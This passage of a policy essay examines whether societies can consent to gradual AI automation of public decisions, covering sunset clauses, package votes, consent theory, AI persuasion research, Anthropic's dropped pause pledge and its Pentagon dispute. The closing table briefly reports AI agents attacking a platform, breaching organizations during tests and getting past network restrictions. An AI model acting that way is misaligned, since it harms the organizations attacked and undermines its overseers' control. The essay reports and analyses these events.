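| Commodity Futures Trading Commission | Little, as long as Congress keeps funding it | Expired in 2013 and still unrenewed in 2019 |

Adler and Walker recommend choosing a default that avoids catastrophe but significantly burdens politically diverse groups, so that all of them press Congress to act. For instance, Congress might link the renewal of two immigration agencies. If it failed to renew them, one could not issue new removal orders, and the other could not issue new visas or work permits to people already in the country. Voters who want strict enforcement and voters who want more immigration would then both need Congress to pass a renewal bill.

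This approach is meant to make a neglectful legislature update the law, and it is less suited to limiting delegation. The drug regulator's fees have been renewed smoothly partly because a lapse would be damaging. Before the 1997 renewal, government auditors estimated that the agency would lose about 700 full-time positions if renewal failed. When refusal would do that much damage, a yes vote is weak evidence that members like what they are renewing.

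The Export-Import Bank offers a better model, since it stopped taking on new business but kept serving existing customers. Suppose the benefits office handles 100,000 claims a year, of which 20,000 are new and the rest are annual renewals. An officer who spends 40 minutes on each claim and works 1,600 hours a year can decide 2,400 of them. If the council refused reauthorization and every claim went back to officers at once, the office would need 42 officers. If officers took over only the new claims while the system continued to handle renewals, it would need nine. The council could afford to keep nine officers, which would give it a realistic option to refuse reauthorization, at least for new claims.

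The effect of a sunset clause also depends on whose authority expires. In most of the American cases, an agency or program loses some of its own power or money. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) instead proposes sunset clauses on the decision-making authority of AI systems. If that authority lapsed at a benefits office, the office would keep its power and duty to pay benefits, but its officers would have to make the decisions again.

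They argue that certain AI systems now function as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They use the term to describe the systems' effects, not to claim that the systems are conscious or have rights. On their account, an AI system's authority comes entirely from the people and institutions that design, deploy and rely on it, and the system can't itself restore that authority after a failure. This is a good argument for requiring those people and institutions to renew the authority explicitly.

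Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues are particularly worried about systems introduced in an emergency, including automated benefit denials, that outlast the emergency and come to seem normal. They want authorization for these systems to expire automatically, and independent boards to have the power to revoke it. They also propose periodic reauthorization more generally, but only as a short item in a longer list, without specifying who would vote, how often, or how people would resume the work. They warn about "governance theater", in which committees multiply while decisions stall. With an expiry date, the system would at least stop if the committee never reached a decision.

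### One function at a time

Reviewing one function at a time can preserve an office that nobody wants, even if each review is careful. With all three functions in place, each group in the benefits office is at −1. The table shows where the groups would end up if the council let only one function lapse, or all three.

| What lapses | Irregular earnings | Long medical histories | Missing papers | Vote to renew it |
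|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | +2 | −2 | −2 | passes 2–1 |
| Recommendation | −2 | +2 | −2 | passes 2–1 |
| Decision | −2 | −2 | +2 | passes 2–1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | fails 3–0 |

If only sorting ended, people with long medical histories would drop from −1 to −2. So would people with missing papers, so both groups vote to renew sorting. A perfect evaluation wouldn't change their votes, because sorting does benefit two of the three groups. The other two functions pass their reviews for the same reason, and everyone stays at −1. The groups could return to 0 only by voting on all three functions together.

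Adler and Walker would instead spread the renewal deadlines over several years. They call a universal sunset law "bold, yet foolish", partly because Congress might have to reauthorize everything at once. Staggering the deadlines spreads out a legislature's work, but if the office's three functions expire in different years, no single vote will cover all of them. The council could compromise by setting one deadline for each office and staggering the deadlines between offices. All the automated functions in housing benefit might come up for renewal in 2030, and all those in school admissions in 2031.

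O'Keefe's process has the same weakness within the functions it protects. It is a general ban with a separate statute for each exception, much like the ban that the three groups adopted unanimously and then dismantled. Congress could examine every deployment thoroughly without ever voting on the total number of decisions that the approved AI systems would make. Requiring each new proposal to report that total would inform members, but in the benefits office better information wouldn't change any group's vote.

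American trade law has a procedure that resembles a package vote. Adler and Walker explain that under what is now called trade promotion authority, Congress accepts or rejects a trade agreement negotiated by the president as a whole. Members can't amend it, and a minority in the Senate can't block it with a filibuster. Adler and Walker suggest similar procedures to speed up reauthorizations. For the benefits office, the ban on amendments would matter more than the speed, because it would stop a councillor from removing two functions from the bill and renewing only sorting.

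But two groups could set aside a rule against separate renewals, one function at a time, just as they could lift the ban. The rule must therefore be entrenched as firmly as the ban, so that setting it aside or changing it takes more than two thirds of the votes.

A higher level of government might give a town some of this protection. If national law required councils to renew all of an office's automated functions together, the two groups on the council that wanted an exception couldn't grant themselves one. They would have to persuade parliament, where a simple majority could still change the law. This would help less if the same three groups existed across the country, because any two of them would also have a majority in parliament.

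### Duties to renew without consequences

For more than a century, the US Congress has had a weak duty to reauthorize spending. House and Senate rules generally bar funding for purposes that current law doesn't authorize, but the rules apply only if a member objects, and Adler and Walker found that apparently nobody ever does.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) report *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) identified 1,447 authorizations that had expired before the 2026 fiscal year began. Congress had nevertheless provided $494 billion associated with 512 of them. In 2019, CBO counted 971 expired authorizations and a little over $300 billion in associated funding.

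Critics call these "zombie programs". The National Taxpayers Union's *Zombie Programs and a $500 Billion Oversight Failure* counts the FBI and NASA among them. RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2026) reported that Congress funded 1,326 expired programs in 2025, but that the CBO couldn't determine how much money 869 of them had received.

These authorizations only indicate to the appropriations committees how much funding lawmakers have in mind. The nickname is therefore somewhat misleading, since most people would take it to mean that the FBI's legal powers have ended. An agency's underlying powers usually come from separate provisions, and the CBO doesn't check whether those have expired. So the totals are poor evidence of what legislatures do when a power ends, though they are better evidence of what happens when a review deadline has no consequences. In the early 1990s, for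 example, reforms to federal environmental laws had support in both parties, but the House leadership and most major environmental groups opposed them. They could shelve the renewal bills because the laws would continue to operate anyway.

Adler and Walker suggest several ways to enforce such deadlines. The House and Senate could make the funding rule apply automatically, although a majority could still override it. Congress could forbid agencies to spend money on expired programs, or let people challenge an agency's action in court on the ground that its authorization had lapsed. A pending bill that the National Taxpayers Union supports would phase out funding for unrenewed programs over three years.

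The court challenge seems the most promising of these for an automated office. If the system's authority has expired, a claimant who was refused could ask a court to annul the refusal and send the claim to an officer. Claimants have a stronger reason than councillors to watch the expiry date, although many would need legal help.

Even a legally binding expiry date can be removed at the first renewal. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which gave the government new surveillance powers, and set 16 of its sections to expire in 2005. According to Adler and Walker, the expiry date prompted a serious debate and numerous reforms, but Congress also made 14 of the 16 sections permanent. It later extended the remaining temporary powers, once simply by changing a 2011 expiry date to 2015. Two groups in the benefits office could likewise vote to remove the expiry date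 for sorting at its first renewal. A rule that protects the package vote would therefore have to protect the expiry date too.

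## Whether these devices can amount to consent to the end state

Suppose the benefits office has every protection described so far. All three automated functions come up for renewal on the same day, nobody may split the bill or attach it to the budget, and changing these rules takes more than two thirds of the votes. If the automated office is renewed under these rules, it is still not obvious that the people it serves have consented to it. Consent to an end state requires four things:

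1. Someone must put the end state to the people as a single question. The original three votes never did this.
2. People must understand it in the respects that matter. A claimant doesn't need to know how the software works, but she does need to know how often it wrongly refuses people like her, whether an officer will hear her appeal, and what going back would involve.
3. People must be able to refuse at a cost they can bear. David Hume made this point in 1752, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) recounts. He imagined a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who supposedly agrees to obey the captain by staying, although he can leave only by jumping into the sea.
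4. The people who consent must be the people the arrangement binds. Homeowners who will never claim housing benefit can't consent on behalf of tenants who do.

The four devices meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Device | Single question | Understanding | Bearable refusal | Same people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitment | Yes, if one ban covers every step | Weak, since nobody has lived with the end state | Yes, since the officers still work there | Only for today's voters |
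| Entrenchment | Only when voters adopt the rule or try to lift it as a whole | Weak, and fixed at the date of adoption | Refusing automation is easy, but refusing the limit is hard | No, since it also binds later voters |
| Sunset clause | Only if every authority expires together | Better, since voters have seen the system at work | Harder at each renewal, as officers leave | Mostly, since each renewal asks current voters or their representatives |
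| Mandatory reauthorization | Only if one vote covers every function | Best, if an outside evaluator reports first | Depends on keeping officers in reserve | Mostly, though a council usually votes for the people |

No device meets all four conditions by itself. A ban can't produce consent to the end state, because voting for the ban means refusing that state. At most, a ban keeps the question open until people can answer it properly.

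Timing is the main difficulty. Refusing is easy before the office automates, but nobody knows then what an automated office will be like. By the time everybody knows, ten years later, the officers who could take the work back have gone. David Collingridge described this dilemma for technology in general in 1980. A council could partly avoid it by automating one district and keeping officers in the others, so that most voters could learn from the trial while refusing was still easy. But a five-year trial wouldn't show what happens in the twentieth year, when the last people who remember how to decide a claim retire.

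### Authorization and consent

A vote can meet all four conditions without being unanimous. If 80% of voters approve the automated office, it would be odd to say that the 20% who voted against it consented.

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke argued in *Second Treatise of Government* that outvoted members of a political community have consented indirectly. By agreeing to join, each person accepts that the majority may "conclude the rest", meaning bind them. Locke thought a community that required unanimity would dissolve almost as soon as it formed, because illness, business and conflicting interests would make unanimity nearly impossible. He allowed the members to agree on a threshold above a simple majority, so his account leaves room for entrenchment.

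The first step is the weak point, because hardly anyone has agreed to join their state. Locke thought that being in a state's territory counted as tacit consent, and Hume's ship was a reply to this kind of argument. The contemporary philosopher A. John Simmons accepts that consent can create obligations but argues that too few people have given it, expressly or tacitly, to support a general duty to obey the law. He defines consent narrowly, in a 1976 passage quoted in *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, as giving someone else a special right to act where normally only the consenter is free to act.

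By that definition, the people who voted no have not consented. But claimants never had a personal right to choose who decides their claims, and nobody asked for their individual consent to the human officers either. Requiring everyone's consent would rule out the old office as well as the new one. A public arrangement can realistically get *authorization*, a collective decision that makes it lawful and gives those who were outvoted a reason to accept it. The four conditions describe when an authorization is good enough to be called the people's consent.

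Some philosophers require less for consent. John Plamenatz and Peter Steinberger count voting as consent, and Steinberger adds everyday acts such as using a public library. Mark Murphy argues that people consent when they voluntarily let someone else's judgment replace their own in some area of conduct. On this view, a town does not consent to its benefits system merely by ceasing to question it. Nor does an officer who signs the system's recommendations unread because she has four minutes per file, since she didn't choose to give up her judgment.

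David Estlund goes further, arguing that if it would be wrong to refuse someone's authority, the refusal has no effect. A supporter of automation might say that claimants ought to accept a system that wrongly refuses 2% of valid claims, since officers wrongly refuse 4%. This may be a good argument for the system, but it rests entirely on the lower error rate, so claimants would have the same reason to accept the system if nobody had asked them.

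Some services can still offer an individual choice to people who voted no. Harry Beran proposed that states formally ask their members whether they accept a duty to obey the law. Those who refused could leave, secede, or live in a territory set aside for dissenters. Critics doubt that these options would make the choice voluntary, but a benefits office can offer an easier choice by letting any claimant ask for a human officer to decide their claim. If a tenth of its 100,000 claims went to officers who each decide 2,400 a year, the office would need five officers, and it would keep some people who know the job. Individual choice would not work for a system that affects everybody at once, such as one that searches every bank account for fraud.

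### What a renewal approves

In a renewal vote, people decide whether to accept the current arrangement. If the system's share of decisions has grown from 41.3% to 51.7% since the last vote, a yes shows that most voters find 51.7% acceptable. It doesn't show what they think of 62.1%, which the share would reach two years later if it grew by the same amount again. They might vote yes every time until the system makes every decision, without ever having wanted a fully automated office.

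One reply is to state in the ballot question that at the current rate the office will be fully automated in a little over nine years, and to ask voters to approve a ceiling on automation for the next two. The ceiling matters more than the forecast because the rate may change.

The council could also ask voters at the start to write down the highest share they would accept. Suppose the median answer is 40%, and a majority later renews the system when the share has reached 51.7%. The difference gives the council a reason to investigate why voters accepted more, though it doesn't invalidate the later vote. Voters may have learned that the system works better than they feared, or they may have grown used to it.

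### Getting used to the system

Elster used the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour to describe one way of getting used to things, which he called adaptive preference formation. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them, so his lack of interest is a poor justification for keeping them from him. If the aim is to satisfy wants, though, keeping them from him does no harm, since he doesn't want them. Adaptive preference formation happens without the person noticing, which distinguishes it from a deliberate effort to be content with less.

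In a town with an automated office, hardly anyone may want to see an officer, and they may have stopped wanting to when the officers left. A renewal vote would then seem to meet the third condition, because nobody would complain about how hard it was to refuse something they no longer wished to refuse.

This can't be a reason to ignore every preference that circumstances have shaped, because then no vote would count, not even the votes of people who grew up with human officers. Adjusting to what is available is also often sensible. But a council can test whether a preference depends on the lack of an alternative by providing the alternative again. Each year the office could assign a human officer to 500 randomly chosen claimants, and later ask whether they would choose an officer for their next claim. That would take about a fifth of one officer's working year.

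If most of these claimants went back to the system after trying both, their choice would be hard to dismiss as sour grapes. If most asked to keep the officer, the town's satisfaction would look partly like resignation. The test is fair only if the officer is competent, since a badly trained one would make any system look better.

### Persuasion before the vote

AI systems may also influence the vote directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing leading AI models with skilled human persuaders. The team, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

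In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on a British policy issue. They then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI model, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in agreement with those of people who had chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

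| Human persuaders | Average shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters were well placed to succeed. All 56 had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

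The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to roughly human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and whether the claims were true made little difference. People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

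In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

Suppose 45% of voters want to renew the automated office and 55% don't. In the study, 48% of the people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 34% for the most successful group of human persuaders. If a fifth of the opponents talked with the AI just before the vote, support would rise to 50.3% and renewal would pass, whereas the human persuaders would raise it only to 48.7%, and renewal would fail. A real campaign would probably have less effect, because the participants had signed up for a paid study, while voters can leave the conversation and many will also hear from the other side.

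Most of the effect also faded. In September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants in the first three experiments again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This makes permanent changes of opinion less of a worry, but a temporary change could still affect a renewal vote, because a sunset clause sets the date years in advance and persuasion can be timed to it.

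Persuasion doesn't necessarily invalidate consent. Campaigners have always tried to change votes, and an AI that gives accurate information can help people meet the second condition. In the study, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. But the company that sells the benefits system has a stake in the result, and its software may already talk to claimants every day. The council could forbid the system to discuss its own renewal. It could also require two yes votes ten months apart, so that a short campaign of persuasion would have to succeed twice.

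### Mill and the slavery contract

These replies all depend on people being able to change their minds later. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considered someone who gives up that ability by selling himself into slavery. He asked why the law won't enforce such a contract when it generally lets people make choices that affect only themselves.

Mill argued that we leave people's voluntary choices alone because a choice is evidence that the person finds the result desirable, or at least bearable. Someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all later choices, so his remaining a slave is no evidence that he finds it bearable, because he can't leave. Enforcing the contract would therefore defeat the purpose of respecting his choices. Mill wrote, "It is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists agree that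 consent to slavery creates no obligation, even if it is sincere.

A people that voted to hand all its public decisions to AI systems, with no way of taking them back, would be in a similar position. Even a unanimous and well-informed vote would be evidence only of what people wanted that day. Mill also noted that the law doesn't hold people to agreements that violate the rights of others, and a permanent handover would bind people not yet born.

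The comparison with slavery may seem extreme. A system that pays housing benefit isn't anyone's master, and people often make irreversible choices, such as donating a kidney or having children. American states can't lawfully leave the union on their own. Mill's argument allows for such cases because he distinguished giving up one's freedom from accepting particular limits on it, which life constantly requires. A kidney donor can still make other choices, and citizens of a state that can't secede still vote in federal elections. An unamendable 30% cap is also a limit of this kind, even if it turns out to be harmful.

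Whether a people can reverse its choices depends largely on which functions it gives up. If it forgets how to sort benefit claims, it can still change its mind about schools and taxes, and even about benefits if it is willing to pay for training. If it also hands over counting votes, judging legal disputes and commanding the police, it may be unable to reverse anything. Mill's argument therefore permits consent to extensive automation if people keep the functions they need to undo it.

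That boundary is hard to draw. If AI systems came to write all the reports that voters and legislators rely on, people would still cast every vote, but they might no longer be able to judge whether to reverse the delegation.

Mill extended his argument beyond slavery, saying that people should perhaps have some freedom to withdraw from any agreement that isn't about money. He cited Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that agreements involving personal relations or services should bind only for a limited time, much as a law with a sunset clause does. Mill thought this was too simple, because a person who has encouraged others to build their plans on an agreement owes them something if he leaves it. A council that ended automation might likewise owe claimants some warning before payments slowed down, which it could give without making the system permanent.

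### Consent to a stopping rule

People often agree to things without knowing the outcome. A patient can agree to exploratory surgery without knowing what the surgeon will find, and can say in advance what the surgeon must not remove. Voters could similarly consent to a rule for stopping automation without knowing what the office will look like when automation stops. This seems the most promising way to reconcile consent with an uncertain end state.

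For example, the office needs nine officers to take back its 20,000 new claims a year, because eight can decide only 19,200. The council could let automation grow as long as nine trained officers still decide claims regularly. If one left and wasn't replaced, the office would have to stop automating further until the voters decided what to do. This threshold is less arbitrary than a 30% cap. Voters can understand it without knowing anything about the software, and it applies while refusing is still practical, at least for new claims.

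But consenting to the rule doesn't mean consenting to everything that can happen before it applies. The office could take all three steps and keep nine officers, and every group would still end at −1. The stopping rule would keep refusal possible, but someone would still have to hold the package vote.

The best-known proposal of this kind is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The statement defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It calls for a prohibition on developing such AI, which could end only with "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and keep it under control.

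Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Meghan, and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon among the signatories. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI scientist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, also signed. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher and signatory, described the call as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban "in the usual sense".

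The statement addresses some of the four conditions. Scientists would assess safety, which most people can't assess for themselves, and the public could still say no. Its wording also makes the two requirements necessary but not sufficient, so a government could keep the prohibition even after both were met.

The statement doesn't name anyone to certify that its conditions for lifting the prohibition have been met. Many of the scientists who know the most about advanced AI work for the companies that want to build it. Counting them toward the consensus would give those companies a say in lifting the prohibition, and excluding them would lose much of the expertise. The statement also sets no threshold for a "broad" consensus or "strong" buy-in. A law would have to settle these details, though a short public appeal could hardly do so.

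Public buy-in is harder to measure than it might seem. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, reports a national US poll in which 64% said that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but people can reject unregulated development and still want their country to reach superintelligence first. In a later poll of 1,004 likely US voters, published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026, 69% favoured a conditional prohibition.

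Both polls measured support for waiting, so it is unclear what result would count as support for going ahead. They also covered only Americans, although superintelligence would affect everyone. Signature counts are no better a measure of support, since only supporters sign. The statement's page shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from another petition, while the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters shows 134,015.

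Whoever certifies the two conditions would in effect decide whether to lift the prohibition. A legislature could divide the job by asking an independent scientific panel about safety and holding a referendum on public support. The prohibition would stay unless both the panel and the voters approved. AI could still sway the voters, and companies close to building superintelligence would probably own the most persuasive systems.

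A legislature could also avoid certification by repealing the prohibition. Unless the prohibition were entrenched, an ordinary majority could repeal it without meeting either condition, and might do so if it feared that a rival country was about to build superintelligence.

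## How competition undoes a limit

A legislature might repeal a limit on AI because it fears that a rival country will go ahead without one. To add a rival to the benefits office example, suppose that two neighbouring countries, A and B, run identical offices for the same three groups. As before, each group loses 1 point if its country automates all three steps. But automation also makes government cheaper, so a country that automates alone can cut taxes and draw employers away from its neighbour. Each group in that country then gains 2 points, and each group in the neighbouring country loses 2.

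| | B abstains | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | A 0, B 0 | A −2, B +1 |
| A automates | A +1, B −2 | A −1, B −1 |

Both countries hold a package vote with every safeguard described so far, but their voters face a prisoner's dilemma. If A's voters expect B not to automate, automating gives them +1 instead of 0. If they expect B to automate, automating gives them −1 instead of −2. They therefore renew the automated office 3–0, and B's voters do the same. All six groups end at −1, although all of them would have been better off, at 0, if neither country had automated.

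The two votes show that people want their own country to automate whatever the other does, but not that anyone prefers two automated countries to two unautomated ones. Neither ballot offered that choice, because each country decides only its own policy. Each parliament could add a second question asking whether voters would give up automation if the neighbour did too, and all six groups would say yes. That answer wouldn't stop the automation, but it would give both governments a mandate to negotiate.

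Competition has this effect only when enough is at stake. If automating alone moved 0.5 points instead of 2, each group would end up at −0.5, and both countries would vote it down. In general, voters renew when the competitive stake is larger than the harm, which is 1 here. Few employers would move abroad because of who decides housing benefit claims, so a limit there may be fairly safe from foreign competition. Limits on military AI, or on using AI to develop better AI, are much more exposed.

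Entrenchment doesn't help a country whose rival is free to automate. If A entrenches its ban, B can automate and gain +1 every year, while A stays at −2 until it has the supermajority to repeal the ban.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Companies compete in much the same way. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that tied the training and release of more capable models to stricter safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, under which the framework "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its safeguards. The pledge mainly concerned catastrophic misuse, but later versions also covered delegation. One threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a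 model reached it, the company would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Expecting competition was therefore enough to remove the pledge, just as the voters in A need only expect B to automate.

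In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons why the old policy had become hard to keep:

1. Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong argument that the risk was low but didn't prove that it was high.
2. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
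3. One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. The research organization RAND had judged the highest of its security levels for AI models "currently not possible".

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Transformer in *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company had hoped its unilateral commitments might lead to a treaty or legislation. He also argued that a company that stopped training frontier models while others continued would lose the credibility to talk about risks. An executive said in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

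Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting, gave the fullest defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought the pledge was distorting Anthropic's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a very damaging pause, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure himself. Any limit with a severe automatic consequence has this problem if the body that would suffer the consequence also decides whether it applies. The benefits office would have the same motive to undercount its automated decisions as it neared the 30% cap.

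Transformer objected that Anthropic kept writing that it "cannot" commit to certain practices alone, when "will not" would be more accurate. That objection is fair for a pause, since a company can always pause if it accepts the consequences, but less fair for security measures that need a government's help. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reported that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such commitments worthless.

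People disagree about how binding the pledge ever was. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, traces an escape clause through the earlier versions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception had therefore expanded to cover ordinary competition before the company dropped the pledge.

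Entrenchment was also weak because Anthropic could rewrite its own promise, the kind of problem Strotz described. Under version 3.0, the board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within Anthropic's governance. Anthropic lists three further versions by 26 May, about three months after version 3.0.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it on balance, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred honesty about that. The new policy requires Anthropic to report publicly on its models' risks every three to six months, and the company kept its existing safeguards. But the reports may reveal a danger without obliging Anthropic to stop, and Anthropic writes most of the assessment itself.

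### Restrictions in a military contract

Three days after the new policy took effect, Anthropic faced punishment for keeping a different limit. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* cites an unnamed source who said the two events were unrelated.

The Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025, the department insisted on access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic said in a later court petition that it had agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The department replied that it could not let a private company dictate how it used its tools in a national security emergency (S&P Global, *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*).

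Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to give way, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. What followed took the rest of the year:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announces that the company is a supply chain risk |
| 3 March | The department formalizes the designation under two separate laws |
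| 26 March | A federal judge in California blocks Trump's order and one designation |
| 27 August | The same court sets that designation aside |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government asks the court to refuse |

The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) reports that in her March ruling, Judge Rita Lin rejected the "Orwellian notion" that a company could be branded a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) protected Anthropic from punishment but expressly left the Pentagon free to stop using its products and move to other AI providers, so it did not protect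 Anthropic's restrictions from competition.

The September ruling went further against Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the second law covers the risk that a supplier may "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks fits that description. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why".

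Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the full court would probably rehear the case. The government argued in its brief that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

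Anthropic kept both restrictions throughout, despite a good deal of pressure. The company told the court that the ban could cost it billions in revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). Yet the appeals court noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. A company can evidently refuse a large customer and prosper, at least if it has many other customers.

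One company's limit may not restrain the buyer, which needs only one willing supplier. In the week of the ultimatum, the Pentagon agreed with Elon Musk's company xAI to use its Grok model in classified systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had the same red lines as Anthropic but still hoped for a deal. If four suppliers each have an independent 0.7 probability of insisting on a restriction, the probability that all four insist is about 0.24. After the September ruling, each supplier also has reason to worry that insisting could get it excluded.

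The Pentagon also had a point about who should decide, since nobody elected Anthropic and another supplier might use its contracts to impose limits that the public would hate. O'Keefe used the dispute to argue that Congress should settle many of these questions. A law against AI-run mass surveillance would bind every supplier, so the government couldn't avoid it by switching suppliers. It would still leave competition with other states, which may be the stronger pressure on weapons.

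### The European postponement

The European Union's AI Act already binds every provider selling in the EU market. It lists "high-risk" uses of AI, including systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and the Act specifically mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. That comes closer to a rule against nominal human control than the French rules on sole reliance do.

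Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Omnibus came into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) also lists new bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material among the amendments.

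The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, citing late technical standards and countries that had not yet named their enforcement authorities. It also presented the proposal as part of a wider effort to simplify digital law and make European companies more competitive. Competition is only part of the explanation, because a company can't easily prove that it meets a standard that hasn't been written. Europe also kept the duties themselves.

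A delay still matters while automation is growing. If the benefits office raises the system's share by a tenth of a percentage point a week, the share grows by about seven percentage points in the sixteen months before the duties begin. The postponement also shows that a limit set above the national level is exposed to competition. As with the GDPR, no national parliament could have loosened these duties alone, but the EU's institutions could. They face competition from the United States and China, just as national parliaments do.

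### Companies that paused anyway

In August and September 2026, two leading companies stopped some of their work while their rivals continued. This is the best evidence that competition does not always undo a limit.

| Company | What happened first | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its AI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face on 11–13 July | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks |
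| OpenAI, August | The same attack | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Its models breached three organizations during faulty security tests | Some higher-risk training, as well as outside cyber evaluations | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, September | An agent got past network restrictions on 20 September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |

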